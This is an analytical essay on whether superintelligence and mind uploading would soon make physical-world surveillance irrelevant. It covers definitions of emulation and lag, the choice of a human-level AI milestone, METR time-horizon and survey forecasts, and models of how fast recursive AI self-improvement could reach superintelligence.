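# Would mind uploading and superintelligence make surveillance of the physical world irrelevant, and how soon?

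## The claim, its parts and the terms it uses

Physical-world surveillance means watching people's bodies, speech and movements with cameras, microphones, satellites and similar devices. Some people who think about the long-run future expect it to become nearly total and try to work out what society would then be like. Others doubt that this question will matter for long. They expect artificial intelligence to match people at most work and then far surpass them, and they expect people to move their minds into computers, which is called mind uploading. If they are right, a heavily watched physical world might last only a decade or two before most of what matters happens inside computers.

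In January 2025 a user of LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI and the far future, raised the first concern in a post titled *Do you consider perfect surveillance inevitable*. To explain "perfect", the user asked readers to imagine that everything each of the world's 8 billion people sees and hears is streamed live on YouTube, day and night. The user was already researching the subject and wanted to decide how to divide the work between arguing that such a world is getting harder to avoid and thinking through what would follow from it.

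One commenter thought near-perfect surveillance was very likely unless technology went backwards or lawmakers passed very strong laws that survived the AI era. Another expected enough surveillance to change policing and strengthen authoritarian governments, but saw no reason why it would become perfect. A third wondered whether the audience would be the public or a powerful AI that somebody partly controlled.

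One reply sorted possible futures by who lives in them. If there was neither runaway AI progress nor a collapse, its writer expected surveillance to be "never perfect, but mostly increasing over time". If no people were left, the question would have no answer. In futures "where most people are electronic", perfect surveillance would be the default, because computers already log nearly everything that happens on them.

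That is only a hint of the opposing view, since its writer expected more surveillance among electronic people and never said that surveillance would stop mattering. But the surveillance would happen in logs and memory, so rules about cameras in streets and homes would cover a place where few people spend their time. The thread's author chose not to pursue digital minds, because that would need a separate discussion of when superintelligence might arrive and whether one power or several would control it.

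Two months later the same author, who signs as Samuel, published a summary called *One pager* (2025). Samuel now thought 99 percent surveillance more likely than 100 percent, with political dissidents and other strongly motivated people still escaping it with some hardship. Samuel expected better law and order in many countries, elites who are easier for the public to control, and rival nations that copy each other's technology sooner. Samuel also gave superintelligent AI a 15 percent chance of arriving by 2030, and wrote that simulating a human brain "might be possible within 30 years but no one really knows". Samuel had therefore considered both technologies, but at odds like these a society under near-total surveillance is the main scenario, and it makes sense to spend years studying it. Someone who thinks superintelligence and uploading are close and nearly certain would expect that society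 to last only a short time.

The full opposing claim is that superintelligence and mind uploading will follow human-level AI within ten or twenty years, that everything important will then move into computers, and that it therefore hardly matters how closely anyone watches people in the physical world before then. This claim seems to have no standard published statement. Parts of it have been published, mostly in arguments about other things, but none of their writers has endorsed the whole claim.

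### The terms

Human-level AI means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, about as well as they do it. A system that writes first-rate software but cannot run a lawsuit or teach a class of ten-year-olds over video does not qualify. *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), sets a lower standard, requiring only a system at least as intelligent as an average human. The claim counts its years from the arrival of human-level AI, so a lower standard starts the count earlier and lengthens the measured time to every later development.

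Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive work, including chemistry, law and military command. Chalmers sets a higher standard, that a superintelligence should be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He also describes an earlier stage, in which AI is more intelligent than any person but falls short of that standard. The usual reason for expecting one stage to lead to the next comes from the statistician I. J. Good, whom Chalmers quotes. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design a better machine, which could in turn design a better one.

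Uploading depends on a different technology, whole-brain emulation, and "emulation" has a narrower meaning than "simulation". Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, draw the line at what happens inside. A simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation also mimics the internal causes that produce them. They give a strict version too. Suppose a brain's state at time t is x(t), and the state changes by a rule f, so that

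x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),

where I is the input from the senses. The output, such as speech or movement, is O(t) = g(x(t)). A computer model has its own state X(t) and its own rule F. The model simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F = f as well, allowing for a one-to-one translation between the two sets of states.

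Taken literally, this standard is too strict. Even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny initial differences grow until the copy and the original behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. Such a copy would do something the original might well have done, though not exactly what the original did.

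*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between simulation and emulation with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model could reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. The diary holds far less information than the brain that wrote it, so many different brains could have produced the same pages, and the model has no information about which one did. An AI that convincingly imitates a dead relative from old messages is a simulation in this sense, and its existence is little evidence of how close uploading is.

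Many writers, including Sandberg and Bostrom, use "uploading" as an informal name for whole-brain emulation in general. The claim about surveillance needs a stricter meaning, in which an upload is an emulation of a particular person, faithful enough to keep that person's memories and personality. Suppose a retired nurse's brain is scanned in detail after her death. The resulting program is an upload if it recognises her brother, remembers the ward where she trained, and makes friends and holds grudges much as she did. A program built from averages over many brains might also think and talk, but it would not be an upload, because it would not emulate a particular person. It would still be a digital mind, a term for any mind that runs on a computer, whether an AI or an emulated person.

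Forecasts often blur the distinction between emulating a brain and uploading a person. Zanichelli and colleagues say they do not address whether personality is preserved, so a date for the first human brain emulation is not yet a date for the first upload. Learning is a further hurdle. A scan can supply a connectome, a map of all the neurons in a brain and the connections between them, but a brain learns by changing over minutes to years, according to its update rules. According to a 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, most demonstrations and feasibility studies leave out these changes. A copy of the nurse built without them might behave plausibly for some minutes but would remember nothing of the conversation afterwards. Nobody has yet faithfully emulated even the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons.

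The last term is lag, the number of years between human-level AI and a later technology. If human-level AI arrived in 2030 and the first human upload in 2048 (dates chosen only for the arithmetic), the lag for uploading would be 18 years. Superintelligence has its own lag, which could be much shorter. People who disagree about dates may still agree about a lag, and vice versa. The 2026 memo estimates that human brain emulation is decades away if AI never reaches the human level, but that it could come several years after AI does, though probably not several months.

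### Four links

With these terms the claim splits into four links.

1. Superintelligence comes within 10 to 20 years of human-level AI.
2. Human uploading also comes within 10 to 20 years of human-level AI.
3. Most consequential activity then moves into computers.
4. Rules about physical-world surveillance made before the move leave no lasting trace.

Superintelligence without uploading might be enough to bring about the move into computers, and so might uploading without superintelligence. The conclusion could therefore still hold if either link 1 or link 2 were false, but not if link 3 or link 4 were. Missing the 10-to-20-year window would matter less. If the lags turned out to be 40 years, the reasoning would still hold, but the physical world would remain under surveillance for much longer, and people would live much of their lives in it.

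Chalmers's argument is a published version of link 1 with looser timing. He holds that superintelligence will come "soon after" human-level AI, in two steps. For the sake of argument, he takes "soon after" to mean within decades at each step, though he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable. He adds the condition "absent defeaters", where defeaters are things that stop intelligent systems from using their ability to build more intelligent ones, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention. A defeater could make link 1 fail by itself. For example, if governments agreed to hold AI at about the human level and enforced the agreement, large numbers of human-level AIs could still work on neuroscience, and uploading might arrive on time without superintelligence.

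The *Digital People FAQ* on Holden Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes, comes closest to link 2. Karnofsky argues that advances in AI this century "could quickly lead" to digital people, by which he means extremely detailed computer simulations of specific people, or to something similarly significant, but he doesn't put a number on "quickly". Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives a timeframe in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He expects powerful AI to fit a century of progress in biology and neuroscience into five to ten years. He thinks uploading is "almost certainly possible in principle", but guesses that technical and social obstacles will keep it outside that window. His view is compatible with link 2, since uploading after fifteen years would satisfy both. But it shows how link 2 could fail while link 1 held, because someone can be very optimistic about AI and medicine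 and still expect uploading to take longer.

Link 3 has two versions, and people who discuss the claim can switch between them without noticing. In the version with uploads, people move into computers. Karnofsky's companion essay, *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, belongs here, since he thinks digital people could be key to a stable civilisation spread across the galaxy. In the other version, only the work moves into computers. AI systems do the research, run the companies and make most of the decisions that shape the future, and nobody uploads. The 2026 memo on emulation leans this way. It predicts that emulated people would cost far more than AI for the same thinking and would probably never compete with it, so uploads might account for little of the activity even in a world that had them.

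What "irrelevant" can mean depends on the version of the claim. If only the work moves, billions of people still have bodies, homes and conversations that can be filmed. Surveillance might then matter a great deal to the people being filmed even if it no longer affected the course of the future. Samuel's definition includes a live feed of everything a person sees, including their screen, so perfect surveillance of the physical world would also capture most of what people do online. It would stop capturing that activity only when nobody could see the activity any more.

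The move might not happen even if both technologies exist. Uploading might stay as rare as space travel, and people might keep making the important decisions themselves, on paper and in person. If people do move, surveillance may or may not follow them. The LessWrong commenter thought it would, because of logging. The economist David Friedman has described a different arrangement, in which a transparent physical world exists alongside a private online one.

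The closest published argument to link 4 is in *The future will be weirder than that*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum about farm animals. It disputes some animal advocates' expectation that advanced AI will make cultivated meat cheap while today's farm lobby goes on blocking it. The post sees "no obvious mechanism by which 2026-era political dynamics still have any force" after AI reaches the human level. The same argument applied to surveillance law instead of meat law would be close to link 4. But the post also urges advocates to keep some attention on possible lock-in, in which an institution or set of values becomes able to persist for a very long time. Taking that possibility seriously means allowing for an exception to link 4.

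Samuel's summary includes a possible example of that exception. Samuel thinks total surveillance "may enable dictatorships with much longer half-lives". A government that had used it to remove every rival could still be in power when activity moved into computers, and could then write the rules there. Links 1 to 3 would all hold, and surveillance policy from before the move would have determined who governed after it.

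Privacy rules could also have lasting effects. Another commenter in the LessWrong thread wanted law enforcement to oversee what people do to digital minds on their own machines, but expected, without much confidence, that strong privacy rights would prevail and leave owners free to torture those minds. If lawmakers wrote a right to keep police out of living rooms and laptops, and courts extended it to such machines, that choice about physical surveillance would still protect the owners after most minds had become digital.

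## Choosing the date from which to count

A lag has to be measured from a starting date. Forecasters have used "human-level AI", or a similar phrase, for three different achievements, which may come decades apart.

AI that automates AI research comes earliest in most forecasts. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published three months later, focuses on a more demanding milestone, the "Superhuman AI Researcher". A company that had one would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Either system might still be very bad at other work, such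 as defending a client in court.

AI that matches professionals in all non-physical work is a much broader achievement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the occupation's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This is close to the sense of "human-level AI" in the claim about surveillance, but somewhat more demanding, since a 90th-percentile accountant is better than most accountants.

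If we also require robots that can do every job, the milestone covers the work of electricians, nurses and cooks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) calls this "full automation of labor", the point when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

Suppose a forecaster expects superintelligence in 2048, the first human upload in 2058, and the three milestones in the years below. All the dates are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

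| Starting point | Year | Years to superintelligence | Years to first upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI automates AI research | 2029 | 19 | 29 |
| AI matches professionals in all non-physical work | 2037 | 11 | 21 |
| AI with robots can do every job | 2046 | 2 | 12 |

The forecaster has only one set of predictions, but could truthfully say that superintelligence will follow "human-level AI" by two years or by nineteen, depending on the starting date. The claim that uploading will arrive within 20 years is false if the count starts in 2029, narrowly false if it starts in 2037, and true if it starts in 2046. If the count started with capable robots, and they took until 2055, superintelligence would arrive seven years before the count began. This is possible because superintelligence requires only cognitive work.

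The choice matters much less to people who expect everything to happen within a short time. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) later found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the scenario's numerical measures was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that rate the same transition would take less than two years, from late 2027 to mid-2029.

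### Where things stood in late 2026

The most widely cited evidence about the earliest milestone comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring AI by its time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays software, machine-learning and security professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI on each task six times and fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task, the curve has the form

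p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the AI's chance of success and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the time horizon.

A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works. It also doesn't mean that the AI has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

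In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which multiplies them by about ten each year. Public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025. If that pace continued, AI would reach tasks that take a person a full working year, about 2,000 hours, in the autumn of 2028. At the seven-month doubling that METR measured for 2019 to 2025, it would do so in mid-2030.

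The horizons are rough estimates. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026 (*Time Horizon 1.1*), it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which equals only about four months of growth at the current pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A more serious problem is that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, as Fithian (2026) shows in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Part of the early growth in horizons therefore took relatively little improvement in AI, since going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30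 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

None of this gives a date for automated AI research, because nobody knows what horizon would be long enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead doubt that any finite horizon corresponds to their Automated Coder.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, the company announced that by its own measurements it already had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and over the preceding six months they had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI also describes the researcher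 planned for 2028 as working under human supervision, so the company could meet its target without having the AI Futures Project's Superhuman AI Researcher, which would let a company do without human researchers altogether.

For the broad milestone, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065, and the median superforecaster gave 2047. These years assume that, before 2100, most of the institute's panel would agree that such AI existed, a condition people often omit when they quote the forecasts. The median estimate of the probability of that agreement was 80 percent. Multiplying the probabilities gives the experts roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050 and a 60 percent chance by 2065, which puts their even-odds year without the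 condition in the late 2050s. This is approximate because it combines medians that may come from different people.

### Why 2028 and 2050 can both be serious answers

The institute's broad milestone covers every non-physical occupation, not just AI research, so its date depends on the occupation in which AI is slowest to surpass professionals. AI could surpass them in 95 percent of these fields by 2035 and still miss the milestone for years because it lagged in, say, psychotherapy and diplomacy. The system must also be for sale at a tolerable price, so a model that a company keeps for its own use would count towards automating AI research but not towards this milestone.

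AI is also unusually well suited to software. Developers can automatically test whether code works and reward a model when it does, but they have no comparable way to tell quickly whether a new research direction was wise. METR's November tests included some tasks that are harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations and METR staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

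Even within AI companies, ordinary work is harder to automate than benchmark tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based horizons at 80 percent success with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, and found the benchmark horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. If both kinds of horizon doubled every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 would mean that real work lagged benchmarks by only about a year and a half. Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would lengthen the delay.

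The institute's panel may also have underestimated the pace of progress. Its experts expected the best horizon at 80 percent success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes. An error about software need not carry over to law or teaching, but it is a reason to take the earlier half of the panel's range seriously. Noisy measurements can also lead forecasters to expect progress too soon. In January, Cotra predicted a 50 percent horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this much too conservative because a new model had scored about 12 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). METR's November figure of 27 hours, on different and harder tasks, is close to the January prediction.

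Different definitions don't explain the whole disagreement. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues also forecast "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which would be better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks. This is a higher standard than the institute's, yet they give it a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. They think automated AI research is likely in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and they expect it to produce the remaining abilities very quickly. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats METR's recent evidence that AI is speeding up AI research as a strong reason to expect full automation sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect rapid progress to superintelligence afterwards. Someone could therefore accept both 2028 for automated AI research and 2047 for all non-physical work.

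### Two wordings, 69 years apart

An older survey shows how far wording alone may move a date. In the autumn of 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. They asked 1,714 of them when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and another 774 when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Both groups were to consider only what was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

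The averaged forecast reached 10 percent in 2027 for all tasks and 2037 for all occupations, and 50 percent in 2047 and 2116. The gap is very hard to make sense of, because occupations consist of tasks, and a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. A similar gap also appeared in 2022, with 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations, and in the first survey of the series, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), whose 352 respondents put all tasks in about 2061 and all occupations 122 years away.

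Grace and colleagues do not know the cause. The people asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to go. This may have brought difficulties to mind. They may also have pictured more physical work, or thought about adoption. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Smaller changes in wording also mattered. People who named a year for a given probability put AI that could do all tasks 17 years away, while people who named a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

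These figures are now out of date. The same researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, but one of those, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved using AI in November 2026. The year 2047 appears in both surveys by coincidence, since Grace and colleagues included physical tasks and the Forecasting Research Institute left them out.

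### When "human-level" is a period

Mathematicians had been unable to settle the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, so by that measure AI is already past the human level. But it is still behind humans at ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none of them met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

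METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon in its best field were a thousand times as long as in its worst, the gap would be about ten doublings. The worst field would then trail the best by three years if horizons in every field doubled every 3.6 months, and by nearly six years if they doubled every seven months. Fields where progress is slower, or where nobody can say when a task is finished, would trail by more. So even on fairly fast assumptions, AI would pass the human level over a period of years, and somebody has to choose a threshold within that period to set a starting date.

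### Stating the starting point

A usable forecast specifies what work AI must be able to do, which people it must match, at what cost, and whether robots are included, and it counts every lag from that milestone. For the claim about surveillance, the best milestone is AI that matches professionals in all non-physical work. If we counted from automated AI research instead, the uploading lag would include the time AI still needed to become good at neuroscience. Robots that can do every job might not exist until after superintelligence. Someone who expects AI to approach the milestone slowly and unevenly can give one date for half of the non-physical occupations and another for all of them, and count from the later date.

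A debater switches milestones by taking the starting date from one achievement and the lag from another. Suppose someone argues that OpenAI will have an automated researcher in 2028 and that uploading will take ten years once AI can do everything a professional can, and concludes that the first uploads will come in 2038. The ten years should be counted from the broader milestone, so if AI reached it in 2047, the first uploads would come in 2057. A sceptic makes the opposite mistake by starting from 2116, when machines can do every job, and adding 30 years that somebody estimated from the automation of AI research. This counts the years between those milestones twice. It helps to ask what people can still do better than AI in the starting year. If the debater answers "law, teaching and most of medicine" when defending the date but "nothing much" when defending the lag, the date and the lag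 refer to different milestones.

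## Estimating the time from human-level AI to superintelligence

Once AI matches professionals in all non-physical work, superintelligence might follow within months or take several decades. AI that is good at AI research produces AI that is even better at it, and most of the disagreement is about whether each round of improvement would be quicker than the one before.

### Good's argument, premise by premise

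Good argued that machines could design ever better machines, and concluded that the first one to surpass people at all intellectual work would be "the last invention that man need ever make". According to Chalmers, Good expected this machine by 2000. Chalmers bases his own version of the argument on three premises: AI will reach the human level (equivalence), AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after (extension), and superintelligence will follow soon after that (amplification).

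For the equivalence premise, he argues that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. The lag begins only once human-level AI exists, so doubts about this premise affect only when the lag starts.

Whether the extension premise holds depends on how people build the AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the process to produce geniuses. Copying a brain has the same drawback, since a more exact copy is no cleverer than the original. Machine learning looks extendible, because developers have made models more capable for years by using more computing power and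 data and better training methods. In some parts of mathematics, AI built this way already surpasses the best people.

The amplification premise is the hardest to defend. It rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI were 10 percent more intelligent than the one that designed it, AI would be more than a hundred times as intelligent after 49 generations, though such multiples may not mean anything. But returns might diminish. If, as Chalmers imagines, a 10 percent gain produced only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on, the total gain would never exceed about 21 percent.

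Even if the thesis holds, it doesn't establish how long a generation takes. Chalmers gets "soon after" by adding that AI would run on hardware much faster than brains. He also notes that the ability that improves itself might be a narrow one, such as programming. Other abilities would then grow rapidly only to the extent that they correlate with programming ability, which is more likely for science than for wisdom. Rapid growth in programming ability alone would therefore not end the lag.

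### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Economists have turned the proportionality thesis into a number, r, that they can try to estimate. The software level, S, is the amount of useful AI work that a fixed stock of chips can do, so S doubles when better algorithms let the same chips do twice as much. Cumulative research effort, R, is all the research on AI software done so far. The number r is how many times S doubles when R doubles once, so S is proportional to R^r.

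Now suppose AI takes over all of this research and the stock of chips stays fixed. Every time S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But ideas get harder to find, so the next doubling of S takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last one. The time it takes changes by the ratio of the two:

(time for next doubling) / (time for last doubling) = 2^(1/r) / 2.

If r = 2, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as much work as the last, so twice as many researchers finish it in 71 percent of the time. If the first doubling took 6 months, the following ones would take 4.2 months, 3 months and 2.1 months, and any number of doublings would take less than 21 months in total. Real software would hit physical limits before then. If r = 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work as the last, so twice as many researchers need twice as long, and the doublings take 6 months, one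 year, two years and four years. If r = 1, every doubling takes the same time.

The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months and that nobody adds any chips.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | about 510 years | over 500,000 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12 years | 82 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 5 years | 10 years |
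| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years | 4.1 years |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

Six months is a reasonable guess for the first doubling. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of given ability has fallen each year to a third of its previous level. That means efficiency has doubled about every seven and a half months, with people doing nearly all the research. If AI made research several times faster from the day it took over, every time in the table would shrink by the same factor. Nobody knows how many doublings separate human-level AI from superintelligence, which accounts for much of the uncertainty.

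Fixed hardware is a sensible assumption for a single year and a poor one for a decade. If the chips available for research keep growing at a steady rate and r is below 1, the same equations give a steady rate of software growth too:

(software growth) = (r / (1 − r)) × (hardware growth).

With r = 0.8, software doubles four times each time hardware doubles. If research hardware doubled only once every two years, software would keep doubling every six months, and twenty doublings would take 10 years instead of 82. For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity has been doubling every seven months.

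Most of the published argument is about whether r exceeds 1. The answer matters a lot for whether superintelligence takes one year or ten, but much less for whether it arrives within twenty years, because an r somewhat below 1 combined with ordinary hardware growth could be enough for that.

### What the models predict

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, Davidson and Houlden built a simulation with three inputs: how much AI speeds up software research when it first takes over that research, the value of r, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They used a central value of 1.2 for r and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In the simulation, r falls as software approaches its limits, so every explosion eventually ends. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that software progress alone would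 compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into that much time.

The model's outputs are in years of progress, so converting them into a lag requires a guess about how much progress separates human-level AI from superintelligence. If the gap is three years of progress at the recent pace, the model implies that a lag of under a year is likely. If the gap is ten years, a lag that short is unlikely, though it could easily be as short as three or four years. Davidson and Houlden call their figures for the limits of software especially speculative. In a discussion of the paper, one of them granted that the range should be much wider, which would put more probability on "really dramatic intelligence explosions".

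Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists other researchers' published estimates of r, including 0.83 from computer chess, 1.26 from computer vision and 1.89 from language models, each with a wide margin of error. Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. It is the ratio of two growth rates, measured on a logarithmic scale. The amount of work AI can do per unit of computing power has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while staff numbers at leading AI companies, which stand in for research effort, have grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year.

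Tadepalli also objects to relying on r alone. The simple model treats more researchers as a substitute for better ones, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, the amount of work AI can do per chip, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks quickly, but research is still limited by the tasks people have to do. Improving capability alone spreads a fixed stock of chips over more tasks, leaving less computing power for each.

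In 200,000 simulated draws from the plausible ranges, both conditions held 49 percent of the time. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, since the inputs are noisy and describe past AI development. The result depends most on how fast efficiency grows. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest growth and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

Human-level AI can already do nearly all research tasks, so from that point the capability condition is largely met and the lag depends mainly on efficiency. The efficiency condition alone held in 56 percent of the draws.

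The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is much more detailed. It starts from METR's time horizons and forecasts the automation of coding, then of research taste (the judgement of which experiments are worth running), and finally superintelligence. It puts fully automated coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did, partly because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

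METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and notes that one of them, which governs whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the forecast date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler alternative has eight parameters. Both groups mostly forecast dates, and a forecaster can be wrong by twenty years about when coding will be automated and still be right about the lag between human-level AI and superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's forecasters predict some of the shortest lags. They count from an earlier milestone than AI that matches professionals in everything, so on their view the lag from that broader milestone would be even shorter.

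### Computing power, training time and harder ideas

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a company suddenly gained a million excellent AI researchers but no more chips, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting to run tests. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how serious this problem would be from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over those years, and they looked at how far the companies responded by using more of it per researcher.

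The result is an elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing power, companies use σ percent more computing power per researcher. Extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips if σ is above 1, for example by designing experiments more carefully, but they soon run out of useful things to do if it is below 1.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ in two ways. With raw computing power as the input, it was 2.58, which means researchers could easily substitute for chips. Because larger models need larger experiments, they also used the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its biggest models. That gave a σ of −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing. On this second estimate,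 a software explosion could happen only if ideas became easier to find as the field advanced. In that case human researchers could have set off an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

The data cannot show which version is right, partly because there are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for OpenAI's ratio of research to training computing power in 2024, 1 to 3, and assumed that every company had the same ratio in every year. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments used 90 percent of the computing power for research and development and final training runs used 10 percent. Assuming the wrong ratio would not affect the result if the true ratio stayed constant, but two such different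 figures for one year make it hard to be confident that it did.

People who expect an intelligence explosion reply that good researchers learn a lot from small experiments. If experiments at a thousandth of full size reliably predicted full-size results, the same chips could run a thousand times as many useful experiments. Sceptics answer that this is a one-off gain unless AI keeps getting better at extrapolating. Better algorithms don't remove the shortage of computing power either, because they make the experiments and the full-sized models more powerful in the same proportion.

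Some algorithmic improvements also work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which, once algorithms need more computing power than is available, further improvements add nothing until more chips arrive. They also offer a less worrying explanation, that developers found algorithms suited to large models because they were planning to build large models. If chips had been scarce, developers might have found different algorithms.

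Training also takes time. If each generation of AI needed a three-month training run, ten generations would take at least two and a half years. Developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten the runs, and some improvements, such as better code for running a finished model, need no retraining. Training time makes it very unlikely that AI would go from human level to superintelligence in a weekend, but it makes little difference over ten to twenty years.

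The measure r already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, since it tracks how much software improves for a given amount of research. But r could fall. Developers can remove duplicated text from their training data only once, and code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at best become twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, which could bring a growth spurt that ends when the remaining problems are the ones AI is bad at. But a system that is good only at narrow optimisation might still find something much more general, such as an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, and the spurt would then continue.

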